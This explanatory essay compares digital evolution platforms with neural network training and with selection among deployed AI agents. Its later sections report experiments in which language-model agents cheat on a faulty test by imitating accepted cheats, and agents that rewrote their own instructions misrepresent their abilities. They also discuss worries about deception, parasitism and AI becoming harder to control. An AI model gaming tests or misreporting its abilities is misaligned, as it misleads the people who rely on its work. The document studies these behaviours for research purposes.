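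Whether two platforms count as independent depends on the explanation being tested. Tierra and Avida share many features that could explain a common result. Adami worked with Tierra before he helped build Avida, and both platforms have templates, hand-written ancestors and competition for CPU time. Agreement between them can't rule out an explanation that relies on any of these shared features. It can count against explanations that rely on something only one platform has, such as Tierra's open memory or Avida's task rewards.

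For example, parasites kept hosts more diverse on both platforms, which is evidence that this effect doesn't require Tierra's open memory. The agreement doesn't show whether the effect would occur in hosts that mate, because the hosts in both experiments copied themselves without mating.

Avida and Aevol are more independent of each other than Tierra and Avida are. Higher mutation rates shorten genomes in both Avida and Aevol, which counts against explanations based on templates or copying time. Agreement between Tierra and Avida would have left those explanations open.

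### An instance of evolution or a simulation of it

Members of the Avida group answer doubts about models differently, by saying that Avida isn't merely a model. A 2005 Discover article that quotes the philosopher Robert Pennock, a member of the Avida team, contains the sentence "Avida is not a simulation of evolution; it is an instance of it".

In *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence*, Pennock (2007) argues that a simulation always captures some relevant property of its target and omits another, and that relevance depends on the purpose. Platforms such as Tierra and Avida therefore simulate the evolution of living organisms in one sense and are instances of evolution in another.

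Avida's programs copy themselves with errors, and some leave more descendants than others, so an experiment on them directly tests claims about what mutation and selection can do. One sound run is therefore enough to show that EQU can evolve in Avida, whether or not its programs resemble bacteria.

*Robustness Reexamined* (Harris 2025) finds a difficulty in Schupbach's account that applies to models but not to instances. The pollen experiments detected a motion in the world, and the hypothesis under test, that water molecules were striking the grains, would explain it. But if several models of an epidemic predict that a measure will end it, the measure's real effectiveness can't by itself explain why they agree, because the models must also be adequate for this question. This difficulty doesn't arise for a claim about evolving programs, because the platforms are instances of what the claim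 describes. If the claim is about bacteria, the platforms are models, and someone has to show that they are adequate.

Avida can be a real case of evolution and still be an unusual one, so its results may not hold for evolution in general. A platypus is a real mammal, but anyone who studied only platypuses would conclude that most mammals lay eggs.

The philosopher Huneman sets a stricter limit, arguing that certain artificial-life simulations can provide only candidate explanations for patterns in nature, because they isolate causal processes that in nature always act alongside many others. This fits survival of the flattest, an idea that came from Avida and still had to be tested in living systems. His argument is less convincing for claims about what evolution can do at all, since those don't depend on which processes are at work in a particular natural population.

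Ofria and colleagues made a stronger claim for generality in their 2002 study of instruction sets. They judged that Avida's results depend no more on its artificial physics and chemistry than results from bacteria depend on the choice to study bacteria rather than, say, flatworms. As evidence, they cited earlier work in which digital organisms had proved useful for studying standard problems in evolutionary biology.

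That comparison has two weaknesses. All the evidence for it came from Avida, and bacteria and flatworms aren't independent of each other, because they share an ancestor and almost the same genetic code. The second weakness matters little for a claim about life on Earth, since other species share that inheritance too. But living organisms don't share the features common to Tierra and Avida, so agreement between two species supports a claim about a third species more directly than agreement between two platforms does.

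Experiments on bacteria don't support every biological claim, however. Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, compares two conclusions that researchers drew from the same 12 laboratory populations of *E. coli*. In three populations, the mutation rate rose about a hundredfold, and researchers inferred that the same mechanism could raise it in disease-causing *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. The laboratory bacteria are closely related to those in nature, which supports this inference.

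The other conclusion concerned the fossil record. In one population, average cell size hardly changed for 300 generations, rose by more than 25 percent in the next 100 and then leveled off again. The researchers suggested that rare beneficial mutations spreading quickly through a population could also explain some sudden changes among fossils. This inference depends much more on whether the extinct populations lived in constant environments and had few beneficial mutations than on how closely they were related to *E. coli*. A digital population that met these conditions might support the inference just as well.

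Parke classes Avida as a computer model but denies that this label, or the label "experiment", settles how much a study can tell us. Pennock's account has a similar implication, since whether Avida counts as an instance depends on the question. On both accounts, researchers have to check whether the platform has the features their claim depends on.

### A procedure for grading results

The steps below sort claims into three grades. A platform-bound claim depends on something specific to the software, or has no support from outside it. A conditional claim holds for evolving populations with a further feature that the claim names. A general claim holds for any population with heredity, variation and differences in reproduction, although the size of the effect may vary.

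1. **State the claim.** Say what it is about and how strong it is. A claim that something can evolve needs no grade, while a claim that it usually does needs all the steps below.
2. **Rule out bugs, artifacts and chance.** If the result fails here, there is nothing to grade.
3. **Trace the result through the rules.** List every feature that might be responsible for it, including features that look too ordinary to mention, such as the ancestor and the way organisms die.
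4. **Change those features one at a time on the same platform.** If the result disappears with a feature that has no counterpart outside the software, the claim is platform-bound. If it disappears with a feature that some other evolving populations have, add that feature to the claim as a condition.
5. **Repeat the experiment on a platform without the remaining suspects.** Count platforms that share a suspect as one platform. If the result fails, look for the difference responsible and return to step 4. If nobody has tried this, the claim stays platform-bound for now.
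6. **Test the claim in the systems it is about.** For living organisms, check both that the conditions hold and that the predicted effect occurs. Grade the claim general only if unrelated systems agree, including living ones, and no condition remains that some evolving populations fail to meet.

The finding that genome length locks in Avida stops at step 4, because the locking depends on organisms having to calculate their own length to request memory. The explanation that EQU builds on simpler rewarded tasks gets further. It survived many changes to the rewards, but all the experiments ran in Avida, so it remains platform-bound until someone tests it elsewhere. Tierra's parasites support a conditional claim, and one of the conditions is access to other replicators' copying machinery. Survival of the flattest comes closest to being general, since the effect had the same direction in Avida,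 viroids and a virus. All three reproduce asexually, however, so for now the claim is conditional on that.

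## Comparing digital evolution with neural network training

Training a neural network resembles digital evolution in that small changes accumulate under rules that someone chose. A network calculates its output from its input using adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Its developers choose a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), takes a small random batch of examples and calculates the gradient, which is how the loss on that batch would change if each weight changed slightly. It then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats with another batch.

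Whether a digital evolution result applies to such a network depends on which of the rules behind it have a counterpart in training.

### Matching the design choices

| Digital evolution | Neural network training | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | Architecture, meaning the network's layers and how they connect | Organisms also need their instructions to copy themselves. A network only has to calculate outputs. |
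| Mutation operators | The optimizer, meaning the rule that updates the weights | Mutations are blind and usually change one instruction. Updates follow the gradient and change nearly all the weights. |
| Task rewards | Loss or reward | Avida pays only for a finished logic task. A loss usually gives credit for a partly correct output. |
| Random seed | Initial weights and order of the data | In digital evolution, chance also affects which organisms die. |
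| Evolutionary history | Pretraining, the long general phase before developers adapt a model to particular uses | A population can bring many variants into a new environment. A pretrained model is one set of weights. |
| Genome length | Number of parameters | Developers usually fix the number before training. Genomes can grow and shrink under selection. |
| CPU time, death and population layout | Usually none | Developers usually train one model, which has no competitors. |

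A neural network's architecture, like an instruction set, makes some computations easier to reach than others. How much this matters depends on the task, as it does in Avida. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reports large differences in performance when architectures optimized for one algorithmic task had to learn another. But architectures optimized for different code and language datasets did almost equally well on all of them.

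Researchers can easily measure the effect of chance if they can run replicates. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained language models with 300 million parameters, five for each source of randomness. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent, they would have combined to about 0.0105, so either source alone may be enough to produce most of the spread, though five models are too few to be sure.

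Pretraining is harder to replicate than finetuning because it costs much more. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), researchers finetuned each model with three seeds to separate chance from other sources of cognitive bias. The paper attributes the biases mainly to pretraining and less to finetuning. To measure the effect of history as Travisano and colleagues did in bacteria, researchers would need several independently pretrained models, each finetuned several times.

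Nothing copies itself in ordinary neural network training, so findings about replication speed, the evolution of genome length or parasites have no direct counterpart. Developers can train with a population of mutated copies, as Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) did in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* to finetune language models with billions of parameters. But an outside program makes and scores the copies, so a copy can't become a parasite by using its neighbor's copying code.

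### Directed updates and blind mutations

In a network with n weights, the part of a random step that lies along the gradient is typically only about 1/√n of the step's length. With a billion weights, that is about one part in 30,000. Half of all random steps also go the wrong way along the gradient.

Selection can compensate by testing many mutations. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, proved that if an algorithm tries small random changes and keeps the best, its steps approach those of SGD as the number of tries goes to infinity. A close match would take an impractical number of tries, since even with 100 weights only about one random direction in 10^31 lies within 30 degrees of the gradient. Yet with 20 tries per step, the algorithm trained a network of 9,854 weights to recognize handwritten digits with over 60 percent accuracy in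 800 steps. Kucharavy and colleagues think this worked because many directions lower the loss. Even SGD's updates were typically about 80 degrees apart when calculated from different batches of four images.

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) also shows that networks evolving by small mutations follow the gradient on average. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) describes natural selection and several training methods with one equation. In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) objects that this equation classifies algorithms without showing which of them could describe a real evolving population. Grimmer derives that SGD can describe one, provided it includes random noise of a specific form to represent genetic drift. Adam, a widely used optimizer, would first need a change to its momentum term, which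 carries earlier updates forward.

*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) counts SGD as a form of selection but considers the objection that the gradient biases its variation. The paper compares this bias to selective breeding, which is still selection, though not natural selection.

The mathematical parallels mostly concern many small changes to continuous weights, whereas a mutation in Avida replaces a whole instruction and often breaks something. One such harmful mutation was a step toward the complex task EQU. A gradient describes only the area right around the current weights, so it can't show whether getting worse first would lead to a better design. Results about how often harmful mutations lead to complex tasks therefore don't carry over to SGD through these equations.

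### One task in three kinds of evolved brain

Researchers can also evolve neural networks instead of training them, so they can change the substrate while keeping selection the same. Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018), in *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence*, evolved three kinds of artificial brain to play a simple game. The brain moves a catcher left and right along the bottom of a grid as a block falls diagonally toward it, and must catch small blocks and avoid large ones. The catcher's four sensors leave a blind spot in the middle, so the brain needs memory of earlier sensor readings.

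Markov Brains are made of logic gates, and evolution can change both the gates and their connections. Recurrent neural networks (RNNs) feed some of their output back in as memory, and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) do this more elaborately. In both kinds of network, the connections are fixed and only the weights evolve. Hintze and colleagues gave every brain ten memory nodes and used the same kinds of mutation for all three types.

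They ran 400 populations of each kind for 10,000 generations. Brains that made the right choice from all 64 starting conditions evolved in 154 populations of Markov Brains, 130 of RNNs and 64 of LSTMs. Chance could explain the difference between Markov Brains and RNNs, but not the much lower number for LSTMs.

Hintze and colleagues then examined how the perfect players stored information. For each memory node, they measured how many bits it held about the block's size, location and direction, beyond what the sensors showed at that moment. They called information "smeared" if one node held bits about several of these features. A node's score is the sum of the smaller value in each pair of features, so a node that holds information about only one feature scores zero. A node with 0.2 bits about direction, 0.3 about size and 0.5 about location scores 0.7 (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3).

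Although the brains had performed equally well in every test, stored information was least smeared in Markov Brains and most smeared in RNNs. When the researchers added noise to the sensors, Markov Brains performed best and RNNs worst.

This is good evidence that the substrate matters, but weaker evidence that smearing makes brains fragile. The three kinds of brain also differ in their connections and in whether their nodes hold binary or continuous values. The trend line relating smearing to robustness is based on only three averages, and the score also depends on how much information a brain stores, since doubling every value doubles the score. Hintze and colleagues note that they did not test RNNs or LSTMs trained by gradient descent, which may store information differently.

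In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared evolution with SGD. They took an image of a skull generated by a network that had evolved in Picbreeder, an open-ended search, and trained another network with SGD to produce the same image. The evolved network had a fairly orderly internal structure, while the SGD network split up parts that belonged together and mixed them with unrelated ones.

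The difference may not come from SGD itself. Picbreeder's networks grew from smaller ones in a search without a single fixed target, while the SGD network had a fixed architecture and one image to match. Kumar and colleagues expect that evolution toward a fixed target would often produce similar disorder.

### How much neural network results depend on design

Reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards, also had problems with replicates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), by Henderson and colleagues, reported that results could change considerably with the random seed, the scale of the rewards and the environment. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) describes how ten runs of one algorithm with identical settings could look like two different algorithms when averaged in two groups of five. All the papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds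 or fewer.

Architecture results had a similar problem. Researchers have proposed many changes to the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, but *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) reports that most of the changes tested brought no improvement when compared in the same code.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with newer modifications on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. They count 20 methods, including the unmodified baseline. Of the 19 modifications, six seemed to raise average accuracy on 12 benchmarks, six seemed to lower it, and seven made no clear difference. Only two improvements, of 0.9 and 0.7 percentage points, remained after a correction for testing so many modifications. The modification that gave the 0.7-point gain failed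 to train stably at 3 billion parameters with any of three seeds.

Even the 0.9-point improvement is less certain than it looks, because Zhao and colleagues estimated the effect of chance from only three baseline runs. Comparing those with three runs of this modification gives a p-value of 0.0053. Multiplying by 19, the number of modifications, raises it to about 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The three largest losses, of 6 to 16 points, are too big for this uncertainty to matter.

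All the modifications used the same training settings, which put any that needed a different learning rate at a disadvantage. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) notes that in small-scale experiments, architectural differences can nearly vanish when researchers tune every model carefully. Results also depend on what is measured. One of Zhao and colleagues' modifications raised the loss by only 2.4 percent but lowered benchmark accuracy by 16 points.

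In neural network training, the effects of some design choices grow with scale. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computation as Transformers to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The effect of choosing Adam over SGD did not seem to change with scale.

Design choices also interact. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) compares changing the optimizer with changing the number of attention heads, the units a Transformer uses to relate words to one another. On a measure of how models' capacity scales, the optimizer had the larger effect in 28 of 30 comparisons, but the number of heads changed which optimizer did best. *OmniOpt* (2026) describes two refinements to the Muon optimizer. Their benefits partly added up in standard Transformers but not in another architecture. Testing one change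 at a time, as Bryson and Ofria mostly did with instruction sets, can miss such interactions.

Chance can still have large effects that don't show up in the usual measure. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports on six runs of a speech-recognition model that differed only in their random seeds. Their word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on recordings similar to the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on another collection.

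Neural network results therefore depend on design about as much as digital evolution results do when they concern small improvements or behavior outside the training data. Final loss is much more repeatable than whether EQU evolves, but the comparison is a little unfair because loss is an average over many predictions, while the evolution of EQU is a single yes-or-no outcome for each population.

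### Whether different networks converge

In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the predictions of language models trained with different seeds first converged, then diverged, and then slowly reconverged. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smaller ones did not reconverge at all.

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations (the internal numbers they calculate for each input) converge on a shared model of reality, even if one network handles images and another handles text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but notes that researchers disagree about what the representations converge to.

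Part of that evidence may be an artifact of network size. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that common similarity scores rise with network size even when two networks have nothing in common. Wider networks can raise the score expected by chance. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare (576 for two 24-layer networks, 2,304 for two 48-layer networks), and researchers often report only the best match, which tends to score higher when there are more pairs.

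Gröger and colleagues estimated the effect of chance by shuffling how they paired inputs between networks. After they corrected for chance, similarity in overall geometry largely stopped rising with network size, but the networks still matched in which inputs were nearest neighbors.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argued that the contrast isn't really between local and overall structure. For each network, they linked all the inputs into a single tree with the shortest total length, then checked which links two networks shared. Agreement on these links also generally rose with model capacity, but weakened when the links' lengths had to match too.

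Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88 percent of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbor, so the tree mostly repeated the local result. They also questioned Gröger and colleagues' correction, which turned a size trend of 0.68 in one family of language models into −0.85 when applied to the best match over all layers. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the trend with language-model size kept its direction, so they consider convergence in overall geometry an open question.

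A network's design can still matter when different networks give inputs the same nearest neighbors. Gröger and colleagues note that earlier work attributed convergence to shared influences such as training data and objectives, so these networks are not fully independent platforms. Networks can also represent the same inputs as similar while organizing the calculation differently, just as the two skull networks produced identical images through differently organized calculations.

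### Survival of the flattest in training

Survival of the flattest is a good test of the comparison because researchers also describe neural network training in terms of flatness. A set of weights is in a flat minimum if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, much as a robust genome tolerates mutations.

The effect was strong in the original Avida experiment, which Wilke and colleagues describe in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001). In each of the 12 competing pairs, one organism replicated more than 1.5 times as fast as its more robust rival but still lost once the mutation rate was high enough.

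Ofria and colleagues' formula for the share of offspring without a harmful mutation helps explain why. If an organism replicates at rate w and its offspring carry U mutations on average, its lineage grows roughly in proportion to w × e^(−U(1 − ν)), where ν is its mutational robustness. Suppose a fast organism has w = 1.5 and ν = 0.3, and a slow one has w = 1 and ν = 0.7. Their lineages grow equally fast when U = ln(1.5)/0.4, or about 1.0. At higher mutation rates, the slow organism's lineage grows faster.

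Random noise in a network's weights creates a similar trade-off. If the noise has variance s² in each weight, it raises the loss near a minimum by about s²T/2 on average, where T is the sharpness, the sum of the loss's curvatures along the individual weights. A minimum with a loss of 0.10 and a sharpness of 40 therefore has a lower average loss under noise than one with a loss of 0.12 and a sharpness of 20 only if s² is below about 0.002.

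This calculation shows which minimum is better under noise, but not whether training will reach it. In Avida, the robust organism's descendants replace their competitors. A single network has no competitors, so SGD itself would have to move it toward flatter minima. SGD's noise also differs from random mutation because it comes from differences between batches of data.

Several experiments suggest that this noise does favor flat minima. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained small networks to recognize digits, with 20 runs at each combination of learning rate and batch size. Smaller batches and higher learning rates make SGD noisier. Noisier runs kept moving between minima for longer and ended in flatter ones, though accuracy on new images hardly changed. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry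 Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that small batches led language models to wider minima and large batches to deeper ones, similar to the trade-off in Avida.

Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, found a case where SGD's tendency toward flat solutions reverses. They solved a simplified network mathematically and showed that SGD favors solutions where the gradient varies little between batches. These are the flattest solutions only if errors in the training labels are equally large and uncorrelated across all the network's outputs. If some outputs have noisier labels than others, SGD can favor sharp solutions. Xu and colleagues reproduced this in several kinds of network, including Transformers. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) still concludes that SGD typically favors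 flat regions, but acknowledges this exception.

Flatness also seems to bring a narrower benefit than many researchers hoped. Kucharavy and colleagues found that networks in flatter minima handled noisy images better but were no better at learning new kinds of digits. They suggest that flatness reflects redundancy, with several parts of the network detecting the same thing. The networks in flatter minima were also trained with smaller batches and with units randomly disabled, so these methods, rather than flatness, may have made them robust.

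*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* recommends distinguishing selection for replication speed from selection for mutational robustness, since both contribute to fitness. Only robustness has a counterpart in training, so the Avida result carries over only as a conditional claim that noisy updates favor solutions that their particular noise disturbs little. These solutions are often, but not always, flat.

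The critical mutation rate doesn't apply to training a single neural network, because the network has no competing lineage. There is also no obvious way to scale the rate to a network with billions of weights, since Comas and colleagues found no significant correlation between the critical rate and genome length even among Avida organisms.

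## Applying digital evolution results to populations of AI agents

A single network in training has no competitors, but after its release it competes with other models for users and computing power. Many companies also run AI agents, language models that use tools and carry out tasks with little human direction. Selection could act on populations of released models and agents, so some digital evolution results that have no counterpart in training might apply to them.

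### Where deployed AI meets the conditions for selection

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI will meet the three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. Later AI models can resemble earlier ones without being copies of them, because developers who train a model from scratch still reuse architectures and datasets that worked before.

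At least four things in deployed AI can meet these conditions.

| What competes | Source of variation | What later versions inherit | What counts as death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model versions | Developers change the data or the training method | Methods and data, sometimes weights | The developer withdraws the model |
| Fine-tuned copies | Further training | Most of the original's behavior, through its weights | Nobody runs the copy or builds on it |
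| Prompts, the written instructions a model receives | People or language models rewrite them | Wording or general approach | Someone replaces the prompt |
| Agent configurations, each a model with its prompt, memory and tools | Someone changes any of the parts | Whichever parts someone reuses | The operator stops running it |

In Tierra, an organism uses its CPU time to copy itself, so more CPU time means more offspring. In deployed AI, running and copying are mostly separate. A scheduler, which divides computing power among programs, can give an agent more CPU time without anyone copying it. How far an agent spreads depends more on which models developers release, companies buy and users choose. Needing more computing power can even limit a model's spread if it raises the price.

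Death is also less final for AI agents than for digital organisms, because a developer can bring back a withdrawn model if its weights still exist. The maker of a failed product can also adopt a rival's design. Hendrycks gives the example of Internet Explorer, which Microsoft ended in 2022 in favor of Edge, which is built on the same technology as its competitor Chrome. Digital organisms usually can't borrow from a competitor in this way.

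In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose checking each deployment for five properties. Three resemble Lewontin's conditions: a source of variation, prompts or other parts that persist, and selection pressure. The other two are the system's ability to create new instances of itself and its ability to reach outside resources such as cloud computers. Rana and Singh also want developers to keep lineage records for prompts, memories and model versions, which would show whether inheritance and selection are happening.

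### A pay rule that reverses which agent spreads

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested how the rule that allocates resources affects which agents spread. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their prompts, answered one arithmetic question in each of 25 rounds. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, errors were free, but each output token (a word or part of a word) cost 1. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the researchers replaced it with a new one whose prompt was a rewritten version of one from the five most profitable survivors. The agents didn't know the rules and received no feedback.

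By the last round, agents in the market with fines got 94 percent of answers right and used 443 tokens on average. Agents in the market that charged for tokens got 10 percent right and used 160. The difference comes from the pay rules. The table shows what an agent with each set of averages would earn per round in either market, and in a market with both fines and token charges, which Pilgrim and colleagues did not test.

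| Charges | Accurate agent (94% right, 443 tokens) | Terse agent (10% right, 160 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 per error | +70 | −350 |
| 1 per token | −343 | −60 |
| Both | −373 | −510 |

When agents are fined for errors, the terse agent typically goes bankrupt in the third round, while the accurate one makes money. When they pay for tokens instead, the accurate agent goes bankrupt in the third round and the terse one lasts until the 17th. When they face both charges, the accurate agent does better only if the fine is above about 337.

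The rule for removing agents also affects which ones spread. If agents earned 500 per answer and paid for tokens, the terse agent would make 340 per round and the accurate one 57. Neither would go bankrupt, so if only bankrupt agents were removed, the terse agent would not spread despite earning six times as much. If the researchers instead removed the two poorest agents every round, the terse agent would spread at any rate of pay.

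Accuracy fell in the second market because agents that wrote out less of their working made more mistakes, although nothing in the market penalized accuracy directly. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. This correlation depends on the model and the task, since an agent with a calculator could be both brief and correct. The experiment therefore shows that selection on one trait can change another, but not that charging for tokens generally makes AI less accurate.

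Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral control, in which they removed two agents at random each round and chose parents at random. Accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 percent, which suggests that the rewriting itself may favor more careful prompts, though with ten runs the rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Compared with the control, final accuracy was significantly higher in the market with fines and significantly lower in the market that charged for tokens, where selection therefore worked against any such bias.

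These runs were very short by the standards of digital evolution. The researchers replaced only about 19 agents per run in the market with fines and 48 in the other market, so selection mostly chose among prompts that had been rewritten a few times at most. The experiment provides little evidence about what would accumulate over thousands of generations.

### Cooperation under different base models

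An earlier paper, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), compared base models, the counterpart of a platform's substrate. Groups of 12 agents played a game in which a donor gives away some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. Donors saw how recipients had treated others. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each model had five runs of ten generations.

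Average resources grew over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. Even with Claude, only three of the five runs produced cooperation. First-generation agents in those three runs gave away 50 to 54 percent on average, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation needs a minimum level of initial generosity. The evidence for this is thin, because even if initial generosity had no effect, there would be a one in ten chance that the three successful runs were also the three most generous.

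The effect of a rule change depended on the model. When donors could spend resources to reduce a recipient's, Claude agents ended up with more resources on average, while Gemini agents punished in 14 percent of encounters and ended up with far fewer. Changing the donation multiplier did not change the overall pattern for any of the three models. When donors saw only the recipient's last action, and not what earlier partners had done, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and not at all among Gemini agents.

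Selection may not have caused these differences. In the runs that Vallinder and Hughes examined closely, new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Cooperation could therefore rise or fall just because new agents rewrote the strategies. The experiment had no neutral control, which is why Pilgrim and colleagues included one in theirs. Vallinder and Hughes also told their agents the rules and asked them to maximize their resources, so some of the change may have come from deliberate planning.

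### Cheating that spreads by imitation

Behavior can also spread when no agent dies or reproduces. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems that included a faulty test. Correct code failed this test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. In most experiments, agents could see what their teammates had submitted and whether it had been accepted.

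In one experiment, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate cheat and have the work accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work. The agents' weights never changed and none of them reproduced, so this is imitation rather than differential survival, and it isn't evidence that selection favors cheating.

Among the six commercial models in the main comparison, seeing an accepted cheat increased cheating in every OpenAI model, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent in GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent in GPT-5.6 Terra. Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which a different Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

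Small design details also had large effects. When no earlier work was on record, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading one sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents in teams whose instructions left out that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. In another experiment, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent after a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

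Imitation can support evolution only if the imitated behavior persists from one agent to the next. Within a single conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rate was 39 percent, so little of the effect carried over.

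Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors without any labels. Cheating reached 34 percent of agents when links were random and 26 percent when neighbors were also linked to one another. A difference in this direction would be expected from digital evolution experiments on local layouts, though Vaid warns that the design had little power to detect one. On the networks' second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

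A selection experiment would need a further rule, such as replacing agents whose code fails the tests with new agents that inherit notes from those whose code passes. If a test were faulty, this rule would favor cheaters from the start. Comparing this rule with random replacement would show how much selection adds to the effect of imitation.

Agents can also change by revising themselves. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents that bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions came to misrepresent their abilities. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, also from 2026, distinguishes selection among existing variants from the inheritance of learned improvements and from agents' own decisions about where to search. Digital evolution is most directly relevant to selection among existing variants.

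### The step from digital organisms to AI

Many arguments that apply evolutionary results to AI start from the idea that natural selection doesn't depend on what the evolving things are made of. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) credits Tierra with establishing that evolutionary dynamics are "substrate-neutral". The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, criticize Hendrycks's conclusions but agree that selection is substrate-neutral.

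This agreement covers whether selection can occur, not what it produces. For example, the same kind of selection shrank Tierra's programs by different amounts under different instruction sets. Hendrycks points out that the Price equation, which describes how selection changes a trait, contains no biology. But the equation doesn't specify which traits help an individual spread, which depends on the rules and the substrate.

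In a 2026 paper, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which AI systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. They write that selfish replication in ecosystem scenarios "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation" (abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*).

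Digital evolution supports a narrower claim about parasitism, because Tierra's parasites depended on access to other organisms' copying code. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, the paper also draws on Avida experiments with hosts and parasites. Researchers added the parasites to those experiments, so the results can't show that parasites tend to arise.

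Even if AI agents copied themselves, they might have no close counterpart to Tierra's parasites, which gained their advantage by having less code to copy. An AI agent's weights can take up many gigabytes, while the instructions for copying them might fill a page, so an agent would save almost nothing by relying on another's instructions. It could gain much more by taking another agent's computing power, as Avida's parasites do. We can't predict from Tierra's results whether this would evolve, because it depends on how well the computers running the agents separate their users.

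The rules also matter in an ecosystem scenario, where AI agents spread on their own. Nobody scored Tierra's programs, but Ray's setting for CPU time determined whether short or long ones had the advantage. The price of computing power and the security of networks would similarly affect which AI agents had the advantage.

Boudry and Friederich's main objection is that AI development is a weak case of Darwinian evolution. Developers change many parts at once, with some idea of what will happen, and adopt improvements from competitors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) likewise replaces random mutation with a model in which programs design their successors, while people control what counts as fitness. These differences matter most for results about which designs evolution can reach. Avida's populations needed rewards for simpler tasks partly because blind mutations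 rarely produce a complex function in a single step, whereas an engineer can write one directly. Results about which existing variant spreads depend less on how the variants arose.

Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to domestication, in which people can select for obedience. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that AI is selected for being useful. Müller and colleagues object that when anyone can download and modify a model, many people do the selecting. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that selection by many people is still breeding, as it was with medieval crops.

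They also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves. Müller and colleagues see it as a step toward an ecosystem, while Boudry calls it breeding because coding benchmarks chosen by people largely determine which agents reproduce. Avida's task rewards work in much the same way, so Avida's results about rewards are more relevant to such a system than Tierra's results about parasites.

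Breeding can still have unintended effects. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarizes the worry that selecting AI for cognitive ability will make it harder to control, unlike breeding animals. Boudry answers that chess computers have become far stronger but no harder to control. The simulated market shows that selecting for one trait can change another, but researchers have to study AI systems themselves to measure whether ability and controllability are linked in this way.

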